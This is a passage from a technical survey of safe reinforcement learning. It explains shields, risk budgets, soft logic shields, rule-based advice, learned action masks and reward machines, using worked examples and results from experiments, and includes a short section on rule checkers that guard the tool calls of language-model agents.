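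In the second task, an adversary patrols the grid and the agent must reach the goal without being caught. The adversary follows a fixed route, but the shield's model allowed it to move in the worst possible way, and the shield used a threshold of 0. The researchers again ran each condition five times. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. So a pessimistic model does not have to ruin performance, although this was one small grid that left the agent enough room to reach the goal.

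### Why small risks add up

Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% risk of falling into lava. Each action is well below the 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk formula leaves out this accumulated risk because it calculates the risk of the current action followed by the safest possible behaviour, whereas the robot goes on to take more risks.

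Designers usually want to limit the total risk of a run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with agents that already respect it. In a version of their five-state example adapted to the robot, a lift takes it to the left or right wing of a building with equal probability. In each wing, one action certainly ends in lava and another is safe. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

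A robot that takes the bad action in only one wing, left or right, has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. A robot that would take it in both has a risk of 1, which exceeds the limit. When a robot in the left wing is about to take the bad action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right wing. Blocking the action may restrict a robot that is within the limit, but allowing it in both wings lets through the robot with a risk of 1. The same problem arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. It disappears when the limit is exactly 0, which is why classical shields can be both safe and minimally restrictive.

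Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield did not observe it. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. In the left wing, the bad action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows it. The shield also allows the bad action in the right wing, so it does not stop the third robot. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the wing it did not observe. It is always safe, but it blocks the bad action in both wings, and in the experiments it was hardly less restrictive than a classical shield.

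A third kind, the saturated shield, has its permissions fixed in advance, for example allowing the bad action on the left but never on the right. It is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. The researchers know of no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach it step by step, starting with a classical shield and going through the agent's choices, either from recorded runs (offline) or as they occur (online). They add a choice to the allowed set only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The online version can update the shield only at the end of an episode, because updating in the middle of a run can let unsafe policies through.

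The table compares these shields on agents trained for reward without regard to safety. "Local threshold" is a shield that limits each action separately.

| Shield | Power management (limit 0.05): total risk | Actions allowed | Drone delivery (limit 0.20): total risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | all | 0.240 | all |
| Classical | 0.000 | 77% | 0.000 | 21% |
| Local threshold | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
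| Built online | 0.047 | 84% | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built offline | 0.050 | 85% | 0.200 | 66% |

In both cases, the local threshold had no effect. The new shields stayed within the limit and generally blocked less than the classical shield, but when the drone moved at random, both kinds allowed 72% of its actions. The new shields also need data, and in most cases they took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness.

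### Sharing out a risk budget

Another way to control the total is to give each step its own allowance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with a task policy, which is trained to maximise reward, and a backup policy, which is trained only to avoid violations. The shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this risk is below the current step's allowance, the action goes ahead; otherwise the backup policy takes over. The whole run stays within the overall limit if the allowances add up to no more than that limit, the backup policy meets it from the start, and the risk estimates are correct.

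Equal allowances are simple but strict. With a limit of 0.05 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005, so the shield would block the corridor, whose risk is 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal shares overly conservative in most cases. They suggest subtracting only the risk of a violation at the current step from the budget and carrying the rest forward.

PROBSHIELD, an earlier method, has the agent itself distribute the budget over the possible next states. In the building with two wings, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and could assign 1 to the left wing and 0 to the right, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It may then take the bad action on the left but not on the right. A robot with the opposite plan would assign 0 to the left and 1 to the right. This avoids the impossibility result because the shield now has information about the agent's plan for the wing it doesn't visit. However,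 the agent must learn to choose budgets as well as actions.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods in four small environments with known transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | PROBSHIELD: return | PROBSHIELD: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
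| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, even though PROBSHIELD can in theory represent better policies. Each method fell short of the required safety level in one task, RECREG in media streaming and PROBSHIELD in colour bomb. Neither shortfall exceeds the reported margin of error, so they do not refute the proofs.

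### When nobody knows the probabilities

Shields need a model of the environment, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because if an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, the shield needs information to tell those states apart. The model can be much simpler than the environment. Their car moved around an area of 480 × 480 pixels, but the model only had to track on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away.

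Data can supply part of the model. The simplest approach is to try each action many times in a simulator and use the observed frequencies as probabilities. If an action leads to no falls in 100 trials, its estimated risk is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate will treat the action as perfectly safe, even though the standard 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to 3.6%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from the intervals instead. At every step, they assume the worst probabilities within the intervals. The agent distributes a risk budget over the next states, much as in PROBSHIELD, and the expected budget after each step must not exceed the current budget even under the worst probabilities. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows is safe. As samples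 accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield blocks fewer actions. After 10,000 trials without a fall, the upper end of the interval for the action above would be about 0.04%.

They tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. They used an overall confidence of 95% and averaged each result over three training runs. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields based on simple frequencies often missed it with small and moderate samples, although they tended to earn good rewards. With too few samples, the robust shields earned less, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the researchers could not build them.

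The proof is stronger evidence here than the test, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 18%. To use the method, someone must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each, because no number of trials can show that an unseen event is impossible. The method also requires samples of the dangerous actions, which are acceptable to collect in a simulator but not with a real robot near a real hazard.

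RECREG can also run without a known model by learning the risks from the agent's experience. Its guarantee then applies only after enough experience, so the agent can break the rule early in training. Goodall and Belardinelli's bound on how often the agent must try each action in each state grows with (H/ε)², where H is how many steps ahead the shield must look and ε is the tolerated error. For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this factor is a million, and the bound multiplies it by the number of states. In practice, the method needed far less experience. Over ten training runs per environment, it reached the desired safety level in almost all of the small environments and missed it mainly in the larger ones.

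### Large state spaces, caution and dependence

Even a perfectly known environment may have too many states to check. A robot and three opponents on a 10 × 10 grid have 100⁴, or 100 million, possible arrangements. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists states one by one, so they restrict it to small state spaces. The largest model in the experiments by Heck and colleagues had about 87,000 states.

Leaving out irrelevant details and splitting up the rules both make shields more practical to compute. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. With 20 possible obstacles, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations, so a separate shield for each would be impractical. The method instead computes one shield per obstacle in advance and combines the relevant ones while the robot is moving.

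Allowing only the actions that all of these shields permit can leave the robot with no action in some cells, for example where one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm therefore removes each such cell, then every action that could lead to it, and repeats this until no dead ends remain. The shield treats areas the robot has not yet seen as unsafe. The robot had no collisions in the experiments. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long as an update. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a slow robot but not for a car.

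For camera images and other very large inputs, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains in it. The shield estimates the risk of an action by running simulations in this model. Over five training runs in Seaquest, the combined system got more reward than the alternatives they tested and had few rule violations. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. But the safety guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the world model, a neural network, and nobody has proved that it is accurate.

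Another objection is that shields are too cautious. The drone results support this, since the classical shield allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. Risk budgets and better data reduce the problem, and shielded agents often learn faster because they spend less time on disastrous actions. Caution is harder to avoid when the model is vague. If the engineer doesn't know whether the floor is slippery, a shield with a strict guarantee has to assume that it is.

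Finally, an agent may come to depend on its shield. If it chooses only from safe actions, it learns nothing about the unsafe ones, and if the shield corrects its mistakes without any signal to the agent, the agent has no incentive to stop making them. The usual solution is to leave the shield on permanently, which is reasonable for a program that runs alongside the agent but makes the shield a single point of failure. Training can reduce the dependence. RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero, so when rewards are never negative, the task policy has no incentive to keep proposing such actions. Penalties for rejected actions have a similar effect, although Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

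### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file, send an email or run a command. A program can check every call against a list of rules before executing it, and so act as a shield placed after the agent's choice. Such a shield usually has no abstract model of the environment, because nobody can list everything a website or a colleague might do next.

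In the water tank example, a program needs no model of the water to guarantee that the valve keeps its setting for three seconds, because that rule concerns only the controller's own actions. To guarantee that the tank doesn't overflow, the program needs a model to predict how the water level will change.

Rules about tool calls can be of the first kind. An example is the rule "after reading a file from the confidential folder, never send an email outside the company". Its automaton has two working states, before and after such a read. The program updates the state after each call and refuses any outside email in the second state. No such email can then go out, whatever the language model writes and whatever instructions are hidden in a web page it reads. The program doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can always refuse a call, and refusing never breaks this rule. For the same reason,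 combining several rules of this type can't produce a dead end.

This guarantee fails if the agent has another way to send data, such as a command line that bypasses the checker. It also covers only the call, not what happens afterwards, so a colleague inside the company can still forward the message. The checker can match a folder name or an email address exactly, but a rule about "sensitive information" needs a classifier, which can make mistakes like any labelling function. The checker also cannot enforce deadlines, such as "answer every complaint within an hour", because blocking calls does not produce an answer.

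Limits on the total risk cannot be enforced without a model, because calculating that risk requires probabilities. Learning them as RECREG does would require many visits to the same state, and a long conversation with tool calls hardly ever repeats exactly. An engineer can still predict some consequences of the agent's actions by restricting it to a closed environment, such as a copy of a file system, and modelling that environment.

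The violation rates reported for shields so far come from grid worlds, games and control problems, and none of those experiments involved a language model. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often a rule checker would stop a harmful tool call. A useful test would need to measure both how many harmful calls got through and how many harmless tasks the agent still completed.

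## Rules that steer learning without forbidding

A shield either allows an action or blocks it. If a detector estimates a 40% chance of lava ahead, an engineer has to choose a cut-off, and every action on the permitted side then counts as safe. Some softer methods use the probability itself to make moving forward less likely. Others treat a rule as advice that counts for less as the agent gains experience. Both approaches can use uncertain or incomplete knowledge, but neither guarantees that the agent will never break the rule.

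### Weighting actions by their safety

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, estimate the safety of each action with a short program in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. For a self-driving car, the program contains:

- the current policy, for example "accelerate with probability 0.5"
- facts about the surroundings, with probabilities from a neural network, for example "there is an obstacle ahead" with probability 0.8
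- safety rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9" and "the car is safe if it does not crash".

Accelerating therefore leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so P(safe | s, accelerate) is 0.28. Like a classical shield's model, the program covers only what matters for safety.

The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

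π⁺(a|s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a|s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′|s)

Suppose the coffee robot's policy strongly favours driving along the edge of the lava:

| Action | Policy π | P(safe) | Product | New policy π⁺ | Hard cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along the edge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Take the corridor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

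The products add up to 0.49, so an action drawn from the original policy has a 49% chance of being safe. Reweighting raises this chance to 75%, and the hard cut raises it to 92.5%. The hard cut is therefore the safer choice here if the probabilities are right.

Reweighting works better when the sensor readings are close to the cut-off. In one of the test games, the agent's sensors might report a 60% chance of fire in one neighbouring cell and 40% in another. A hard shield that rounds these readings treats the first cell as certainly on fire and the second as certainly clear, while the soft shield gives the moves into these cells weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

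Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is always at least as safe as the old one, according to the program's own probabilities. This guarantee is much weaker than a classical shield's. If the robot's policy were (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), it would still drive along the edge 95% of the time after reweighting. If all the actions were equally dangerous, reweighting would not change the policy.

### Why differentiability matters

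With a typical hard shield, the agent draws actions until the shield accepts one. The learning algorithm then usually updates the network as if the accepted action had come directly from the network's policy. This mistake can prevent the agent from finding the best policy even when its safety information is perfect.

Suppose the robot takes the corridor and does well. A typical policy network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A policy-gradient update raises the corridor's score and lowers each other action's score in proportion to that action's probability. If the update leaves out the soft shield, it lowers the lava edge's score in proportion to 0.6. It should use 0.24, the probability that the shielded robot would have driven there.

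Computing the correct update requires the derivative of π⁺ with respect to the network's parameters. ProbLog provides this because it compiles the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Yang and colleagues use a standard theorem about policy gradients to argue that their method converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect.

When that information is uncertain, the agent can still take an unsafe action, be rewarded for it and learn to repeat it. Training therefore includes a safety loss, −log P(safe | s), calculated for the reweighted policy and multiplied by a weight α. The loss is 0.29 in the robot example and would be zero for a perfectly safe policy. The program calculates the safety of every available action, so the network can learn about dangers without trying them, but the shield still has to stay on after training.

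### How well soft shields work

Yang and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and with a hard shield. The agents collected stars among fires, dodged ghosts in a version of Pac-Man, or drove around a race track without touching the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps in each of five runs. The shields got their facts from image networks that were more than 99% accurate. The table gives the violations during training as a fraction of a fixed ceiling for each task:

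| Task | No shield | Hard shield | Soft shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The soft shield's return was at least as high as the hard shield's in every task. Its biggest advantage was in racing, where the rules were incomplete. They covered grass near the car but not the car's speed, so a car can slide off the track after an action classed as safe. On the smoother track, the hard shield was worse than no shield, and removing the safety loss raised the soft shield's violations there from 0.18 to 0.42.

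These agents were still far from safe. In Pac-Man with one ghost, 0.65 corresponds to roughly 4,500 violations per run. The weight of the safety loss, α, also needs tuning. With α = 5, the return was lower in every task than with any smaller weight tested, and violations were higher than with the best weight. The researchers chose α for its low violations in these same tasks, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

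### Looking beyond one step

The program can look further ahead, but each evaluation then takes much longer. In Pac-Man, increasing the horizon from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased evaluation time from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With a four-step horizon, an evaluation took 27 seconds, which is too slow for training.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by learning the long-term risk from experience. Their agent chooses between options, which are routines such as "drive to the next junction on the left" that run for several steps. An option is safe only if every step is safe, so small risks add up.

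A network called a safety critic estimates the probability that a whole option is safe. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

target = P(safe | s, a) × [chance the option ends + chance it continues × estimate from the next state]

Suppose a step is 90% safe, the option is certain to continue, and the critic's safety estimate for the rest of the option is 80%. The target is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the old estimate was 0.90 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.81. Low safety estimates spread backwards from the danger, just as value spreads backwards from a reward in Q-learning. The shield then reweights the options by the critic's estimates, using the same formula as before.

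This was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten runs per method. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it might fail to stop in front of pedestrians. A critic that learned alongside the policy led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step soft shield. A critic trained in advance led to 98% fewer, but it used extra data from a separate collection phase. On the larger map, the agents that chose one step at a time never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield did, and with the critic learning alongside the policy, it had 87% fewer violations than the same agent without a shield.

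Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules, perfect sensors and ready-made options. The experiments are good evidence that a longer horizon helps, but they don't test how well the method works with uncertain knowledge.

### Rules as temporary advice

Rules can also recommend actions. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) take rules that other researchers had learned on easy versions of a task and use them to speed up learning on harder ones. One of their environments is DoorKey, a grid in which the agent must find the key that matches a door, unlock the door and reach a goal. A typical rule is "pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door and you are carrying nothing".

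Their method, SR-DQN, changes how a deep Q-learning agent chooses actions but leaves the update of the Q-values alone. Such an agent normally takes a random action with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. SR-DQN uses the rules in both cases:

1. When exploring, it gives recommended actions a weight ρ and all others 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and one recommended action out of four, the agent picks that action 57% of the time instead of 25%.
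2. When exploiting what it has learned, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + ε × weight. Suppose the recommended action has a Q-value of 0.5 and another action has 0.6. At ε = 0.5 the adjusted values are 0.70 and 0.66, so the recommended action wins. At ε = 0.05 they are 0.52 and 0.61, so the agent's own estimate wins.

The multiplication can penalise the recommended action when Q-values are negative. If two actions both have a Q-value of −1, the adjustment at ε = 0.5 lowers the recommended one to −1.4 and the other only to −1.1. These tests are unlikely to reveal the flaw because their rewards are never negative.

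On 8 × 8 DoorKey grids with two or four keys, SR-DQN earned more than twice the return of ordinary deep Q-learning, averaged over five runs. It also beat an agent with a reward machine, and the rules added at most about 5% to the training time. On a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, all the methods did equally badly. The agent did worse when ρ was 0.5 or less, or close to 1, because the rules came from simpler tasks and were not fully reliable. In DoorKey, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules kept some influence until the end.

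Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, use rules to steer PPO in two ways. One of them, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the probability of each recommended action by a factor of up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and only the third action is recommended, its probability rises from 10% to at most about 18%. The factor falls to 1 as training goes on, which leaves ordinary PPO.

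### Rules in the loss

The other variant, H-PPO-SymLoss, lets the agent choose its actions as usual and adds a symbolic term to the training objective. It first builds a reference policy from the rules. If the rules recommend one of three actions with a confidence of 0.8, that action gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two get 0.2 each, which rescale to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

The new term has the same form as PPO's objective, but it compares the current policy with this reference instead of with the previous policy. PPO stops rewarding an increase once an action's probability exceeds the comparison value by a set margin, typically 20%. If a recommended action turns out better than expected, the symbolic term pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.67 × 1.2 = 0.8. If the rules don't recommend the action, the term stops pushing at 0.2. The term never encourages an action that turned out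 worse than expected, which limits the damage from a wrong recommendation. Its weight also falls during training.

Murari and colleagues tested both variants with rules that left out part of the task. In OfficeWorld, for example, the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, but the rules covered only coffee and sent the agent to the office too early. SymLoss learned slowly but reached the highest return, while Product learned fastest but levelled off at a lower return.

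The ranking was reversed in WaterWorld, where the agent touches moving balls in a prescribed order. The rules covered the red and green balls, and the harder tasks added other colours. With one extra pair of colours, Product reached a return of nearly 0.6, but SymLoss did worse than plain PPO. The researchers suspect that SymLoss's extra loss term restricted exploration too early. Product was also the only method that came close to the best possible return in DoorKey with a 16 × 16 grid and four keys. A rule in the loss can refine behaviour that already succeeds, but it does little to help the agent succeed for the first time.

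Logic tensor networks put whole formulas into the loss. They give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace "and", "or" and "if" with smooth functions. In a common version, "if A then B" has the truth value 1 − A + A × B. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.3, the rule has a truth value of only 0.37, and training adjusts the networks to increase it, which can mean raising B or lowering A. Training on a wrong rule can therefore damage perception by making the network stop recognising the objects the rule mentions.

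SymDQN, which Amador and Gierasimczuk introduced in 2025, adds modules of this kind to a deep Q-learning agent. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing shapes with different rewards, and the modules help it recognise the shapes and predict the rewards. Amador and Gierasimczuk reported that the modules improved the agent's performance and precision, but the grid is too small to show how the approach would scale.

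### Learning when a rule applies

Every method described so far needs a labelling function. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) shows how to learn one from the agent's mistakes. The engineer provides a precondition for each action, such as "write 1 in this Sudoku cell only if there is no 1 in its row or column". The agent receives the board as numbers or as an image of handwritten digits, and is told only whether a move broke the rules, not what the cells contain.

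A network assigns probabilities to the possible readings of the board, and a logical circuit excludes impossible ones, such as those in which a cell contains both 1 and 2. The method uses these readings to calculate the probability that the precondition for a move was true, and corrects the network if that probability disagrees with the outcome. To choose a move, the agent takes the most likely reading and blocks every action whose precondition is false in that reading. PPO then trains the masked policy.

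This method blocks forbidden actions outright, but it relies on a learned model to read the board, so the agent breaks more rules early in training. Han and colleagues ran 16 tasks, including the four below. For each task, the percentage is the share of training episodes with at least one violation, and the number after it is the final reward.

| Task | PPO | Probabilistic logic shield | Learned mask |
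|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100%, −5.2 | 18.3%, −3.3 | 4.3%, 2.7 |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100%, −0.6 | 98.2%, −1.6 | 1.5%, 1.0 |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | 100%, −2.3 | 11.2%, −2.1 | 0.2%, 1.0 |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100%, −2.2 | 53.7%, −1.4 | 2.5%, 0.8 |

Hard masks suit puzzles because the rules are exact and a single illegal move counts against the whole episode. A soft shield that leaves each illegal move a small probability will eventually allow one. These results therefore don't carry over to a slippery floor, where actions can be more or less risky.

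Another experiment shows that a rule can help an agent learn more from a single mistake. Han and colleagues trained two agents on one illegal move. The agent that learned from penalties became less likely to repeat that exact move, while the masked agent also avoided three related moves. The same generalisation would spread the effects of a false precondition to related moves, but the researchers leave incorrect constraints to future work.

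### Shields for several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use soft shields to encourage cooperation between agents. They also extend the method to Q-learning by adding the safety loss to the usual error in the Q-values. "Safe" here means that an agent follows a norm, which may not involve physical danger.

In Stag-Hunt, two agents each earn 5 if they hunt a stag together, but an agent that hunts one alone gets a penalty. Hunting a hare always earns 2. Agents without shields learned to hunt hares. With a shield against hunting hares, both agents hunted stags and earned 5, as expected, because the shield already encoded the solution. A grid version was a harder test because the agents also had to find each other and the stags. Pairs without shields caught 0.09 stags per episode, pairs with a weak shield caught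 12.8, and pairs with a strong shield caught 77.3.

The study also includes a rule that is wrong for its setting. Five agents could pay into a common pot, which the game multiplied and shared out equally. When the multiplier averaged 0.5, every contribution lost money for the group. A shield that made some agents contribute lowered the average reward. When the agents shared a network, the ones without shields also contributed more, even though this lowered their reward. Shared training can therefore spread the effects of a bad rule from a few shielded agents, just as it can spread good habits.

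### What a wrong rule costs

A soft shield makes a wrong rule easier to overcome than a hard shield does, but it does not correct the rule. Suppose a program wrongly gives a harmless shortcut a safety probability of 0.1 and a detour 0.9. A hard shield with a cut-off of 0.5 would block the shortcut permanently. With a soft shield and an initial policy of (0.5, 0.5), the agent still takes the shortcut one time in ten, so it can learn that the shortcut works well. But the underlying policy has to favour the shortcut by 90% to 10% before the shielded agent takes it half the time. The safety loss pushes the policy away from the shortcut throughout training, because it is calculated as if the program's probabilities were correct.

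Wrong advice does less harm if its influence fades to zero, because the agent eventually follows only what it has learned. The agent may still lose time or settle into a poor policy that the early advice encouraged. Fading also removes the benefit of correct rules, so it is better suited to rules about how to do a task well than to rules about what must never happen.

There is less evidence on wrong rules than on incomplete ones. Veronese et al. and Murari et al. used rules from easier tasks, and most of those rules remained useful in the harder tasks. Neither paper counts violations. A stricter test would reverse some rules and measure how much return the agent loses and how long it takes to recover.

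An engineer can combine the two approaches in one program, forbidding some actions and only discouraging others. If P(safe | s, a) is exactly 0, the reweighting formula gives that action a probability of 0. However, the formula looks only one step ahead, so the agent can still reach a state where every action has a safety of 0, and there the formula divides by zero. A classical shield keeps the agent out of such states.

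## Tasks and rewards written as automata

Shields and advice leave the reward unchanged, but a designer can also put knowledge into the reward itself. The reward is usually a black box to the agent, which receives the numbers but not the code that produces them. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) see little reason to hide this code, since someone has to write it anyway. They write the reward as a finite automaton, called a reward machine, and let the learning algorithm use its structure.

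### The coffee errand as a machine

A reward machine consists of a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for paying rewards. At each step the labelling function reports which events have just occurred. The machine's current state and these events determine its next state and the reward. The coffee errand needs two working states and two end states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
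|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee machine | Holding coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Lava | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Holding coffee | Office | Delivered | 1 |
| Holding coffee | Lava | Failed | 0 |
| Holding coffee | Anything else | Holding coffee | 0 |

Suppose the robot crosses the office on its way to the coffee machine and then comes back:

| Step | Robot enters | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
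|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee machine | Holding coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor | Holding coffee | 0 |
| 5 | Office | Delivered | 1 |

The robot enters the office from the corridor twice and earns different rewards, so its position alone cannot determine the reward. Pairing the environment's state s with the machine's state u solves this. After each action, the environment produces s′, and the machine moves from u to u′ according to the new events. The reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action, so the whole system is an ordinary MDP. On a grid of 108 cells, the machine's two working states give 216 pairs, and any standard algorithm can learn a value Q(s, u, a) for each pair and action.

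### Three ways to use the structure

Pairing the states gives the agent a memory, but the algorithm still doesn't use the machine's internal structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose three ways to use that structure to learn faster.

One method, CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines), uses each experience to make one update for every working state of the machine. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, and ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for making that move without coffee. CRM also updates the estimate for making it with coffee, because the table lists the reward the robot would have earned. With a learning rate of 0.5, that estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, although the robot has never held any coffee. By the time it finds the coffee machine, it has already learned part of the way to the office. When Q-values are stored in a table,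 CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

This reuse assumes that the machine's state affects the reward but not the robot's movements. If carrying a full cup slowed the robot, a trip without coffee would be misleading evidence about a trip with coffee.

HRM, the hierarchical method, treats each move from one machine state to another as a subtask. It learns a separate option for each subtask, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. If the errand requires both coffee and mail in either order, the higher-level policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer. However, HRM trains each option only to finish its own subtask quickly. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The coffee option takes the robot to the nearer coffee machine, so the errand takes 13 steps instead of 9.

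The remaining method, automatic reward shaping, pays extra rewards along the way. It first computes a value for each machine state, as if the agent could trigger any transition it liked in a single step. With a discount of 0.9 and a final reward of 1, the values are:

- Delivered and failed: 0, because the episode is over.
- Holding coffee: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
- No coffee: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The method then defines a potential Φ(u) = −V(u) and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to every reward:

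| Transition | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Wander with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Enter lava without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Enter lava with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The extra reward of 0.9 for driving immediately into lava does not encourage the robot to do so, because the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.9 over a whole episode whatever it does. For example, if the robot wanders forever without coffee, it gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + …, which is also 0.9. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and affects only how fast the agent learns.

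Early in training, though, the lava can still attract the agent because its bonus arrives all at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they cannot give bad end states a lower potential, because the proof requires all end states to have the same potential. Parac and colleagues do give failure a very low potential in their later system. This punishes failure, but the proof no longer applies to their version.

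### The original experiments

In the 2020 experiments, the baselines also received the machine's state, so the comparison measures how much using the machine's structure helps beyond having a memory. All the event detectors were perfect.

In an office grid with four tasks and 60 runs per method, CRM quickly learned to solve every task optimally and far outperformed Q-learning. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. The advantage over Q-learning was much larger in a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent makes objects from raw materials and rewards are rarer. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in these grids but not in environments with continuous states.

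In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, had to run back and forth between two points. After training, CRM averaged 9 laps per episode. HRM averaged about 6 because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot it. DDPG, the underlying deep-learning algorithm, was no better than random on its own, even after 30 million steps. In another task, the robot had to pass a chain of points and earned its reward only at the last one. HRM did best, and CRM was unreliable because relabelling the experience rarely produced a reward.

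CRM and HRM need less experience than Q-learning, but they can take much more computing time. With all ten tasks in the Minecraft-like grid, training took 1.3 minutes for Q-learning, 49 for CRM and 62 for HRM. The extra computation is worthwhile for a real robot, whose steps are slow and expensive, but not for a fast simulator if plain Q-learning would eventually learn the tasks.

### Machines from formulas and plans

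A program can translate a temporal-logic formula into a reward machine. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office), where F means "now or at some later step", describes the errand without the lava. Once the robot reaches the coffee machine, only F office remains to be satisfied. Each distinct formula left to satisfy becomes a machine state, so the full formula and F office give the two working states in the table.

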